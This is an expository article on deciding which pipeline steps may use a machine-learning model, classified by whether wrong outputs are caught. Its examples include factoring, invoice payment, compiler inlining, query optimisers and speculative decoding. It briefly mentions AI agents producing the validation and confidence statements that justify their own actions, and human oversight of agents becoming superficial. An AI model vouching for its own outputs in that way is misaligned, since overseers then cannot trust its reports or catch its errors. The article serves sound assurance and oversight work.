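# Where a Machine-Learning Component's Mistakes Can Be Caught: Deciding Which Steps of a Pipeline May Use One

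## The problem and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models now perform some of the steps in many processes that have to give correct results, including ones used in compilers, databases, engineering analyses, medical records and mathematical proofs. A *pipeline* is a process made of a chain of steps, each of which works on what earlier steps produced. A *learned component* is a step of the pipeline that a model performs. The model may be anything from a small predictor to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. All of these models make mistakes, so somebody has to decide which steps a model may take over. A model's error rate is only a partial guide, because a mistake that adds a few milliseconds of delay in one step can ruin the final result in another.

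### One model in three places

Suppose the number 8,633 is printed on a page, and someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give it. The answer is 89 and 97. An ordinary program can find them by trial division, trying 2, then 3, then 4, and so on until a number divides 8,633 evenly. It needs to try at most the 91 numbers from 2 to 92, because two factors of 93 or more would multiply to at least 8,649. It reaches 89 on its 88th try.

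A model could choose which candidates to try first. The program needs only one division if the model puts 89 first, but 91 if it puts 89 last, which is three more than without a model. The answer is correct either way, as long as the program keeps the list itself, so that the model can reorder candidates but not drop them.

A model could also skip the search and propose the two factors. If it proposes 87 and 99, the program multiplies them, gets 8,613, and rejects the proposal.

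A model could instead read the number off the page. Suppose it misreads 8,633 as 8,638. The later steps then correctly factor 8,638 into 14 × 617 and multiply the factors to check the result. The check passes, even though these are factors of the wrong number. No later step can detect the mistake, because none has access to the page.

Suppose the model makes a mistake one time in ten, wherever it is used in the pipeline. If it chooses candidates, its mistakes slow some runs but make no answer wrong. If it proposes factors, it wastes a tenth of its proposals, but again no answer is wrong. If it reads the digits, one run in ten starts from the wrong number, and nearly all of those runs end in a wrong answer that looks right. (Occasionally the misread number is prime, and the search finds no factors.) The same error rate is therefore harmless in the first position, contained in the second and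 dangerous in the third.

### Requirement, specification, checker

The *correctness requirement* is the condition that the pipeline's final result must meet. People usually state it in ordinary language, such as "give me two factors of the number on this page". A *specification* is a version of the requirement, or of part of it, that is precise enough for a check to use. For the factoring step, with input N and output p and q, the specification is that p and q are whole numbers greater than 1 and p × q = N.

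A specification can fall short of the requirement in two ways. First, it can omit a necessary condition. If the specification in the example left out "greater than 1", the useless answer 1 × 8,633 would pass. People often omit such conditions. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that writing checkers for LEDA, a software library of graph and geometry algorithms, revealed unwritten assumptions, such as that a network has no isolated points. Second, the specification can cover too little of the task. The one above relates p and q to N but does not relate N to the number on the page, so it cannot catch the misread digit.

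A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects one output without relying on the component that produced it. Here it multiplies and compares. (Other tasks need a *certificate*, extra data that comes with the output and lets a simple checker confirm it. Factors need none.) Checkers have two properties worth keeping apart. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat a specification ψ as the set of all acceptable pairs of input x and output y, and a checker as a function V that returns true or false. With the certificate left out, their definitions come to this:

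- V is *sound* if, whenever V(x, y) is true, the pair (x, y) belongs to ψ. A sound checker never accepts an output that violates the specification.
- V is *complete* if, whenever (x, y) belongs to ψ, V(x, y) is true. A complete checker never rejects an output that meets the specification.

Namjoshi and Zuck call soundness essential and completeness desirable. They also point out that a checker that rejects everything is trivially sound.

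Rejecting a correct output is also a fault, but a less serious one than accepting a wrong output, because the pipeline can then use its *fallback*. The fallback is what the pipeline does when the checker rejects an output or when no output arrives. Suppose a factoring checker accepts a pair only if the smaller factor comes first. The model proposes 97 × 89, the checker rejects it, and the program falls back on trial division, which finds 89 × 97 after at most 91 divisions. The pipeline loses some time but still returns the right answer. Without a fallback it would return no answer, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. This argument holds only if the fallback is correct and the delay is tolerable. If the requirement includes a deadline, the lost time can make the result wrong.

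Real checkers waste effort this way. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports on LLM agents that build parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software. In one arrangement, a checker decided whether the system could claim success. In 156 attempts, it held back 11 correct parts.

### What an accepted result still rests on

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted result to be right. In the factoring pipeline, it contains the multiplication routine, the specification, the hardware and whatever reads the digits, including a model if one does that step. A model that proposes factors is outside the trusted base because the checker checks its output before a result is accepted.

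Researchers who study checkers have long known about this weakness. McConnell and colleagues insist that a checker must work from the original input, and they suggest that it keep a private copy that the program under test cannot change. For example, a checker for a sorting program that only confirms that the output is in order would accept a list with the wrong entries. In the factoring task, the original input is a number on paper, so a private copy would help only if something other than the model had read the number. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) states the same limit formally. An accepted output is correct only if the input met the conditions that the checker assumes. In the factoring task, one such condition is that N is the number on the page.

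A small trusted base is easier to get right, but it can still be wrong. LEDA has a program for a matching problem, which is to choose as many links of a network as possible so that no two share an endpoint. Alkassar and colleagues note that the description of the algorithm and its code fills 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. The people who wrote the checker had argued that such programs were so simple that their correctness was evident. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that when researchers tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the chosen links belonged to the network. Specifications can fail in a similar way. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), on a pipeline that checks railway signalling data against formal rules, lists two remaining risks, which are that a rule may be wrong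 and let errors through, and that errors may go undetected because nobody has formalised the rule that covers them.

### Four kinds of step

Every learned component falls into one of four kinds, according to what can happen to its wrong outputs.

| Kind of step | What defines it | Example in the factoring task |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-only | Any output of the component leaves the final result correct, though perhaps slower or less good | Ordering the candidates |
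| Exactly checked | A sound checker examines every output before the pipeline uses it | Proposing the factors |
| Partly checked | A check catches some wrong outputs and misses others | Reading the digits, with a digit sum to compare |
| Silent | Wrong outputs look like right ones and reach the result with no signal | Reading the digits, with nothing to compare |

Suppose the sender of the page also sends the sum of the number's digits, 20, by a route that bypasses the model. If the model misreads the number as 8,638, the digit sum is 25 and the pipeline stops. If it misreads the number as 8,336, the digit sum is still 20, so the pipeline delivers the wrong answer, 16 × 521. The check is worth having, but it misses some misreadings. Adding it also changes the step's kind without changing the model, so the kind is a property of the step in its pipeline, not of the model alone.

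Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, makes a similar distinction between the outcomes of individual actions when LLM agents run commands and edit files. An action can succeed, fail cleanly, or fail silently. In a clean failure, the agent gets an error and can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong way without an error. Which outcome occurs depends largely on the form of the agent's output. An instruction to insert text after line 12 contains nothing that a program could compare with the file, so an outdated line number goes undetected. If the same edit quotes the text around it, an outdated quotation fails to match the file.

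Later steps in a pipeline may do little to dilute silent mistakes. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that handle e-commerce tasks, silently corrupted 167 values that the agents' tools returned, and 146 of those corruptions (87%) altered the final output. Damage was greatest when the corrupted value came early in the workflow, as the reading of digits does in the factoring task.

### Where the idea comes from

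Checking a result without redoing the work is an old idea. McConnell and colleagues trace it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra gave a partial check for multiplication. The modern theory starts with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker judges a program's answer on one input, may run the program on other inputs to do so, and has to be right only with high probability. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher took a different approach after an early release of their software library, LEDA, wrongly declared that some networks could not be drawn without crossing lines. From about 1995 they rewrote the library around what were later called *certifying algorithms*, which supply with each answer a certificate that a simple checker can confirm. Safety engineering addresses a related question about software tools such as compilers and test programs. Its standards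 classify these tools by what a fault in the tool could do to the finished system and, in some standards, by how likely someone is to catch the fault.

### Why average accuracy does not answer the question

In a 2023 experiment, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 in two roles on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot must rearrange blocks into a given pattern. GPT-4 first wrote plans, and 40 of its 100 first attempts were valid. It also judged whether plans were valid, and it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid plans, according to the counts in Samani and Atkeson's *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026).

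GPT-4 is more accurate on average as a judge, with 61 correct verdicts in 100, than as a planner, with 40 valid plans in 100. But a robot could more safely use the planner, because an ordinary program, the validator, can test each plan against the rules of the puzzle and the goal. With the validator in place, the robot executes no invalid plan, however many GPT-4 writes. If GPT-4's own verdict is the only check, 92 plans get through, and 38 of them are invalid. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a newer one would surely do better at both jobs, but the robot's safety would depend on how much better only if the model's verdict were the only check.

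In the CAD experiment, too, the average accuracy doesn't separate the failures that were caught from those that weren't. With the checker, 60 of 156 attempts failed, for a poor average accuracy of 62%. But 53 of those failures produced no valid solid, which anyone can see, and the checker correctly held back 3 more. The system presented the other 4 wrong parts as finished. All 4 came from a single task, an L-shaped bracket whose written description allows two readings of the depth of its base, so they point to an ambiguous specification at least as much as to the model.

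The missing quantity is the *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a check lets through. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and f is the false-accept rate, then the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted is

e × f.

For GPT-4 as judge, the error rate e was 45/100 and the fraction of errors that went uncaught, f, was 38/45, so 38 in 100 outputs were wrong and uncaught. With a sound checker, f = 0, so e affects only the resources used. In a silent step, f = 1, so every wrong output gets through. The formula doesn't apply to performance-only steps, because their outputs can't make the result wrong. Average accuracy gives at most e, and e alone is not enough to determine whether a pipeline is safe.

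Even e can be misleading. Samani and Atkeson warn that an LLM's errors can be rare and large, and that an average hides such errors. A digit reader that is right 99.9% of the time may make all its errors on one smudged typeface, in which case the 99.9% is no guide to its accuracy on a batch of pages in that typeface. They add that any estimate of reliability holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced the evidence.

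## How to classify a step in a pipeline

A step's kind depends on what can happen to its wrong outputs, so classifying it requires knowing more about the pipeline than about the model. Suppose an office wants a language model to help it pay suppliers' invoices. To be correct, the pipeline must ensure that every supplier receives the amount the office owes, once, by the due date.

### Split the activity into units

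"Processing invoices" is too broad to classify as one step. It includes deciding which invoice to handle first, reading the amount and the bank account off a scan, and writing to the supplier when something doesn't match. No single check could test an ordering, a number and a letter, so each task needs to be a separate step, with one kind of output and one way of deciding whether that output is acceptable.

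*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes handing a task to an AI agent only when there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the task should be split further until each piece fits an existing check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Splitting doesn't always achieve this. A program can compare the figures in the office's letter with the database, but a person still has to judge the letter's tone.

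Splitting a requirement into units can also leave parts of it unchecked. If a program checks the figures in a letter and a clerk reads the wording, perhaps nobody checks that it is going to the right supplier. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, therefore requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement. A reviewer who looks only at the units left over from the automatic checks will miss anything that belongs to no unit.

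### Imagine the worst output

Next, replace the component's output in thought with the worst output that the pipeline would let through. If the final result would still be correct, the step is performance-only. In symbols, let Y be the set of outputs of the permitted form, and let g(x, y) be the pipeline's final result on input x when the component outputs y. The step is performance-only if

g(x, y) meets the correctness requirement for every input x and every y in Y.

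The model doesn't appear in this condition, so replacing the model doesn't change the answer. The answer does depend on Y. Ordinary code has to enforce the permitted form, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Y must also include everything the component can do, such as sending an empty reply or taking an hour to answer. If the component is an agent with permission to write to a database, Y includes every possible write.

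In the invoice office, the worst ordering of the queue puts the most urgent invoice last. If the office clears the whole queue every day, it still pays everyone on time, so the ordering is performance-only. If it clears only half the queue each day, an invoice could sit at the back until it is overdue, so the ordering can make the result wrong. The office could fix this with a rule that moves invoices to the front as their due dates approach, provided it can always clear those.

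Reading the amount fails the test at once, since the model could read €1,480 as €148,000.

The form in which a model is allowed to give its output can matter more than the model's skill. In Althoubi's benchmark of 640 code edits, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the text had shifted by one line. Edits that identified it by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time. Edits that quoted the surrounding text failed without corrupting the file.

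### Look for an independent check

If a step's worst output can make the result wrong, the step is exactly checked, partly checked or silent, depending on what determines whether an output is right and for how many outputs. A step is silent if its only check is an expert's later inspection of a sample, because wrong outputs outside the sample still reach the result. The inspection shows how common such errors are but does not stop them.

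A step's output can pass several checks and still be wrong. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow in which a Claude model extracts the fields of an invoice. Later steps repair badly formed output, look for duplicates, match the result against a database and send some cases to a person. These checks mainly catch outputs that are malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous, and don't necessarily show that a value matches the document. If the model reads €1,480 as €1,840, the format and duplicate checks won't catch the error, because the output is still a well-formed number and duplicates nothing.

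A purchase order would help because it gives the agreed price independently of the model. Comparing the two amounts would catch the €1,840, but not a wrong bank account number, which the office would have to check against its supplier records.

Asking the same model whether it read the amount correctly is not an independent check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns of systems that produce the validation and confidence statements used to justify their own actions. Tan allows one exception. If someone has proved a checker sound, it doesn't matter who wrote it, even if it was the model itself. Without a proof, separate development is useful evidence that the checker is sound.

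### Follow a rejected output

When the comparison rejects an amount, the office could send the invoice to a clerk or ask the model again until an amount passes. Retrying is safe with a sound checker but risky with a partial one. Suppose the model is wrong 80% of the time on 100 badly scanned invoices, and a check accepts every right amount and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first try, the check accepts 20 right amounts and 20 wrong ones and rejects the other 60. If a clerk handles those 60 correctly, 20 of the 100 payments are wrong. If the model instead retries until every invoice passes, with independent errors each time, right and wrong amounts continue to pass in equal numbers, and about 50 payments are wrong.

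The classification also depends on whether anyone can undo the act that follows the step. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A check counts only if it happens while the act can still be prevented or undone. A month-end comparison with bank statements might find every wrong payment, but only after the money has gone. If the office holds each payment for two days and can cancel it in that time, a check on the second day still counts.

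### Record the class and what would change it

The office's record for one unit might look like this:

| Entry | Reading the amount on an invoice |
|---|---|
| Worst output | Any amount up to the limit that the payment program enforces |
| Check | Comparison with the purchase order, before payment |
| What the check misses | Errors on invoices that have no purchase order |
| On rejection | A clerk reads the scan |
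| Class | Partly checked |
| Evidence | A clerk's own readings of a sample of past invoices |
| Reasons to reclassify | A new model or scanner, a change to the ordering system, more invoices without orders |

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends a registry of this sort that lists what the team delegates, why, and how well the delegation has worked. It also recommends recording false-acceptance rates. It argues that every delegation should be easy to reverse because organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more.

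### Tan's framework

Tan, a mechanical and aerospace engineer at Queen's University Belfast, has published the closest existing framework. It assigns each unit of an engineering workflow to one of five regimes.

| Regime | What produces or accepts the result | Guarantee | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A deterministic checker tests each AI output against an approved specification | Every accepted output meets the specification, if the checker is sound | Exactly checked |
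| B | A score accepts or rejects each AI output, with a threshold set on a labelled sample | With stated confidence, errors among accepted outputs stay below one limit and the share accepted stays above another | Partly checked |
| C | An authorised person accepts an AI draft ("adjudicate") or does the work with AI advice ("assist") | Nothing goes out without that person's recorded decision | Partly checked at best |
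| D | An established non-AI tool does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's output | No learned component |
| E | The work proceeds without AI, usually by hand | No AI output contributes | No learned component |

Tan declines to rank the regimes because they give different kinds of guarantee. Regime A gives a logical guarantee about each output. Regime B gives a statistical guarantee that holds only for one population of cases and one version of the model. It limits the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is different from the false-accept rate. In the batch of bad scans, for example, the false-accept rate was 25%, but half the amounts accepted on the first try were wrong. Regime C guarantees that somebody with authority made the decision, but not that the decision was right.

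Tan first asks whether AI should take part at all. If an established tool does the job and AI would add nothing of value, the unit goes to D. If AI can't usefully contribute or isn't allowed to, the unit goes to E. If AI may advise but not produce the result, the unit goes to C as "assist". Tan then classifies the remaining units by how their results can be accepted, choosing A if a checker exists, B if a calibrated threshold exists, and human adjudication otherwise. If somebody could write a checker but hasn't, Tan records it as a target and doesn't count it as existing.

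Performance-only steps and silent steps don't have regimes of their own. Ordering the invoice queue, which affects only performance, would probably be in A, with a specification that any complete list of the invoices meets. Silent steps are in C, since a unit without a checker or a threshold goes to a person. This could hide a problem, because if the person has no way to see an error, the step is still silent in practice.

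Tan separates classification from *readiness*. A unit's regime determines what kind of assurance it needs, and the unit is ready when the evidence for that assurance is in place. That evidence can be a mathematical proof, data, a recorded decision by someone with authority, or engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. If a reviewer's authorisation lapses, the unit stays in regime C but is no longer ready, and the work returns to the process used before AI.

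Tan also derives when a model behind a gate (a rule that accepts or rejects its outputs) does better than the existing process. Let a be the share of cases in which the gate accepts the model's output, and q the existing process's error rate on those same cases. Among accepted outputs, let η be the share that violate the specification, and γ the share that meet it but still miss the requirement. If the fallback does as well as the existing process on rejected cases, the share of correct results changes by at least

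a × (q − η − γ).

With a sound checker, η = 0 and the formula is exact. Suppose the gate accepts 80% of cases, people make mistakes on 3% of those, and the specification misses a fault in 1%. The gain is 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.01), or 1.6 percentage points. But if the gate accepts mostly easy cases, and people make mistakes on only 0.5% of them, the gain becomes a loss of 0.4 points even with a sound checker.

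### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Of the workflow's 17 units, one was in regime A, six were in D, and ten were in C (four adjudicated, six assisted). None was in B, because a one-off analysis has no recurring population to sample.

The unit in regime A was writing a CAD program to draw the spar. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or the engineer's reference program. The gate ran Claude's program, reloaded the resulting shape and made 23 checks, for example that the centre of each hole was within a thousandth of a millimetre of its specified position. Tan had earlier tested the gate on 15 deliberately damaged versions of the reference program, including one with a hole 1 mm out of place, and it had rejected them all. Claude's program passed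 all 23 checks on its first attempt. If it had failed, Claude would have had two more attempts, and if those had also failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same gate.

Conventional software then calculated the stresses. It divides the shape into small elements, and a trustworthy stress value should barely change as the elements get smaller. Tan had set the largest acceptable change at 5% before the run. In the flanges, the wide strips along the top and bottom of the beam, the stress rose from 182.6 megapascals with medium elements to 246.5 with fine ones, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer result. Although even the higher value was only 53% of the permitted 469 megapascals, the software did not pass any of the four stress criteria, which were left to engineering judgement. It passed the two buckling criteria because those results were stable as the elements got smaller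 and were well above the required value.

The cause was a gap in the specification. Tan's rule excluded the area near the clamped end of the spar, where a misleading peak was likely, but the troublesome peak appeared at the other end, where the load enters. An AI system had helped draft the acceptance criteria, and Tan had approved them before the run without noticing the gap. But because the rule was fixed in advance, nobody could adjust it afterwards to obtain a pass.

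This is a single case, run once, and Tan devised the framework, approved the criteria and made the engineering judgements. One accepted program doesn't show how often the model would succeed. The gate has been tested and reviewed, but not proved sound. Tan had no manual baseline to compare with, and doesn't claim to have saved time or to guarantee the workflow as a whole. The study shows that someone can classify the steps of a real engineering workflow this way, but it is unknown whether two engineers would split and classify the same workflow alike.

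### Compensating for components that nobody can fully assure

Tan names *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) as the closest earlier work. Bloomfield and Rushby start from safety-critical fields such as aircraft flight control, where confidence in a component depends on understanding in detail how it works. Nobody understands a large learned model that well, and testing it from outside gives very low confidence, so they conclude that the rest of the system has to compensate.

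One option is to add a guard, a well-understood component that checks the learned one while it runs. A guard can make a step exactly checked, and it suits tasks whose results are hard to produce but simple to check. Another option is to compare the learned component's results with those of a second, separately developed component. This improves reliability, but how much is very hard to establish because both components may fail on the same inputs, so the step is partly checked.

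In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They favour the second and consider aligning opaque models intractable. Their advice is easiest to follow when AI does a small part of the work. They concede that a guard for a perception system may also need AI, and that correctness is hard even to specify for a general-purpose assistant. In those cases, the step will be partly checked or silent, and the model's error rate matters a great deal.

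Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation also supports Tan's concern about specifications. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend more of it on the specification than on the checker.

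### Common mistakes

One mistake is to class a whole activity by its best-checked part. In Tan's study, a program made 23 checks on a CAD model, but the design was not exactly checked, because a person still had to judge whether the geometry suited the analysis. The opposite mistake is to class an activity by its least checkable part, for example by banning AI from all report writing because no program can judge prose, even though a program could easily check the figures in the tables.

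Another mistake is to count a person's approval as a check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. When oversight failed, participants had run tests and inspected outputs, but not in a way that would expose the hidden defect. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Asking for approval more often may not help, since *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant approval can become superficial.

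Tan found a similar problem in the records of an earlier run of the wing-spar analysis. Some checks were described as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only unrecorded human judgement. None of the 22 items that Tan audited was ready. A signature is a check only if the signer can compare the output with something that would reveal an error. A clerk can catch the €1,840 error by comparing the payment with the scan, but not from a list of payments alone.

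People can also come to treat a suggestion as the result. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a care robot for elderly people. An AI system drafts a list of hazards that covers mechanical failures and collisions but omits how a confused user might behave. The engineer checks the entries on the list and so misses the omitted hazard. Although the engineer formally makes the decision, the AI's worst draft can still make the final list wrong.

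In a theoretical model, Siddique assumes, rather than measures, that engineers reviewing an AI-drafted hazard list spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying it, which leaves little for finding what it missed. Under the model, it is better for the engineer to write a list first and then ask the AI for gaps. If the AI can only add entries, its bad suggestions mostly waste time, though the engineer might still drop a hazard because the AI didn't mention it.

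### When errors are rare and cheap

The worst-output test can seem too strict. Few people would want to formally classify a step before letting a model suggest titles for meeting notes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty can skip their delegation procedure, because the overhead could exceed the value of the task. Bloomfield and Rushby also want safety commitments to cover representative risks as well as the worst cases.

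The test classifies a step but doesn't forbid anything, and an office may reasonably accept a silent step whose errors do little harm. It is hard to know that the errors are rare, though, because silent errors produce no reports. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a fault in software that passes requests to language models. The fault deleted parts of users' conversations while every request returned a success code, and they discovered it only because a separate benchmark showed unexplained drops in quality. They argue that the severity of a failure depends almost entirely on how detectable it is. Their five failures are too few to support so general a claim, and a typo in meeting notes does little harm even if nobody notices it. But their catalogue does show why a lack of complaints is poor evidence of a low error rate.

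Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale. If a model processes 50 million documents a year and makes an unnoticed €20 mistake in one of every 10,000, those 5,000 mistakes cost €100,000. The objection is most convincing when ordinary code limits the damage, for instance by refusing any payment above €50 and any daily total above €500. The office can then work out the most it could lose before anyone notices, and decide whether a check would cost more.

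## Steps where a mistake costs only time or quality

Engineers can ensure that a model's mistakes in a step affect only time or quality in two ways. They can have the model choose among options that are all correct, or they can let it guess freely and have an exact procedure correct the guess.

### Choosing from a menu

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor, make many choices of this sort. One is whether to *inline* a function, replacing a call with a copy of the function's body. Inlining saves the overhead of the call and often allows further simplifications, but the copies can make the program larger. No known method can quickly find the best set of calls to inline in a large program, so compilers use *heuristics*, rules of thumb that engineers have tuned by hand. The compiled program computes the same thing whichever permitted calls the compiler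 inlines.

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced a heuristic in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, with a small neural network. The heuristic decides whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. For each call, the network receives 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function, and returns yes or no. The paper's rule was "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code", so ordinary code still checks whether inlining a call is allowed and does the copying. Programs compiled this way were up to 7% smaller than those compiled with LLVM's own setting for minimizing size. All training happens before release, so the compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same source.

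Google uses the method in Chrome on mobile devices, the Fuchsia operating system and the Google Search app for Android, according to *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a talk at a 2025 meeting of LLVM developers. A paper from the same project, also called *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), replaces the network with a C++ heuristic that a language model writes. Over more than ten production programs, the heuristic cut size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the network. The heuristic has 143 lines, against 2,115 in LLVM's hand-written one.

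Chen and colleagues note that the compiler checks whether inlining is legal before it consults the heuristic, and they conclude that the output is correct for any heuristic that fits into the compiler. That conclusion is safe for a network that only returns yes or no. But when a model writes the heuristic as C++ code that runs inside the compiler, the code can in principle do more, such as alter the program it is inspecting or never finish, so someone has to review those 143 lines or restrict what they can touch.

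A database query likewise states which data the user wants but not how to fetch them, and the database can usually choose among many plans that return the same answer. For example, if a query combines four tables, the database can join them in different orders and by different methods. A component called the *query optimiser* generates plans with rules that preserve the answer, estimates how much work each would take, and runs the one with the lowest estimate. These estimates are often badly wrong, so this is an attractive place to use a model.

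Tian (2025), writing from Microsoft in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, says that companies remain hesitant to use learned query optimisers because they are hard to explain and debug, cost a lot to train and run, and may slow queries down when the workload changes. Tian finds that companies prefer adding to their existing optimiser over replacing it. Microsoft's SQL Server, for instance, compares the number of rows it expected with the number it got and adjusts its assumptions for the next run of the query. Google's BigQuery also uses records of earlier runs to improve later plans. As of late 2025, Tian knew of no production optimiser with a language model in its critical path.

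Two systems described in 2026 show how large the gains can be. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute*, use a model to choose among plans that the existing optimiser produces. On production workloads it cut processor use by up to 30%, but they expect only about 4% of the service's roughly 100,000 projects to gain 10% or more. Nakandala, Korlapati and colleagues, in *Ultron*, describe a system that the data-platform company Databricks uses in production to choose between two ways of joining tables. It looks up how large the tables were when the same query last ran, so it is more a memory than a model. In a two-week trial on customers' queries, 86% of eligible queries ran faster and half ran at least 25% faster, but the worst ran 2.5 times slower. These figures are noisy because other work was running on the same machines.

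All of this holds only if the model chooses among plans rather than writing them. If it rewrites the query or the program itself, the new version may not mean the same as the old one, so the step needs an equivalence check.

### Correcting a guess

Suppose a program must find a key in a sorted list of a million. Binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, needs about 20 comparisons. A *learned index* instead uses a model to predict the key's position. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, describe a search that finds the key even if the prediction is wrong. The program checks whether the key lies before or after the predicted position and moves in that direction, doubling its steps until it has passed the key. It then runs a binary search on the stretch in between. If the prediction is off by η positions, this takes at most about 2 log₂ η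 comparisons. An error of 8 positions requires about 6 comparisons, and the worst possible error requires about 40, twice as many as with no model.

Some corrections remove only one kind of error. A *Bloom filter* is a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. It never wrongly answers no, but it sometimes wrongly answers yes. In a learned Bloom filter, a model answers first, and an ordinary filter stores the members that the model would have missed. The builder knows the whole set in advance and can find every such miss, so the combined filter never wrongly answers no either. The rate at which it wrongly answers yes is only an estimate, and Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii warn that the estimate holds only if future queries resemble the test queries. A wrong yes wastes a little time if it only sends the program to look on a disk, but it is a wrong result if it blocks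 someone's web page.

Language models now use guesses that are then checked and corrected. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full run of the model. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large target model evaluates all the guesses in a single run. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for correcting the guesses that leaves the distribution of the target model's text unchanged, whereas keeping every guess that looks plausible would change it. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it.

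1. Draw a token x from the draft model.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it fails, discard it along with everything drafted after it. Draw a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q), the positive part of the difference.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and the draft model is much too fond of A.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
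| Draft model, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 | 1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rule rejects a third of the drafted As, which is 30% of all drafts. The positive part of p − q is (0, 0.3), so every replacement is B, and the totals match p exactly.

The same argument works for any number of tokens. The chance that the draft model proposes x and the rule accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is whatever is left over, 1 − Σ min(p, q), and this equals Σ max(0, p − q) because the probabilities in p add up to 1. That sum is also the number by which step 3 divides to make its probabilities add up to 1. The two cancel, so replacements contribute exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and

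min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The proof holds for any q. If the draft model always proposed B, 40% of its proposals would be accepted and the rest replaced with A, so the output would still be 60% A.

A bad draft model therefore costs only computation. If the rule accepts each guess with probability α, independently, and the draft model makes γ guesses at a time, one run of the target model yields on average

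(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.7 and γ = 3, that is 2.53 tokens per run, for about 1.58 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding (leaving out the draft model's own share). If α falls to 0.1 and each draft run takes 5% as long as a target run, the whole process is about 3% slower than with no draft model. On an 11-billion-parameter model, Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times. Even a simple table of which word tends to follow which, whose guesses the rule accepted about 20% of the time, gave a factor of 1.25 in translation.

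The method is now routine. Google Research reports using it for the AI Overviews in Google Search, and *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes adding drafting to models that already run on phones. The method guarantees that the text has the same distribution as the target model's own text, but not that the text is true. Drafting is a performance-only step, so if the target model misreads an invoice, drafting won't correct the error.

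A small change to the rule removes the guarantee. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding a tolerance to the acceptance test, so that fewer guesses are rejected when the target model is uncertain. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 raises the chance of accepting a drafted A from 0.667 to 0.767, and the share of A in the output from 60% to 69%. The extra speed may justify this, but the draft model now affects the text, so the step is no longer performance-only. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, found that relaxed rules largely preserve scores on common tasks but weaken safety behaviour much more, so ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to judge the damage.

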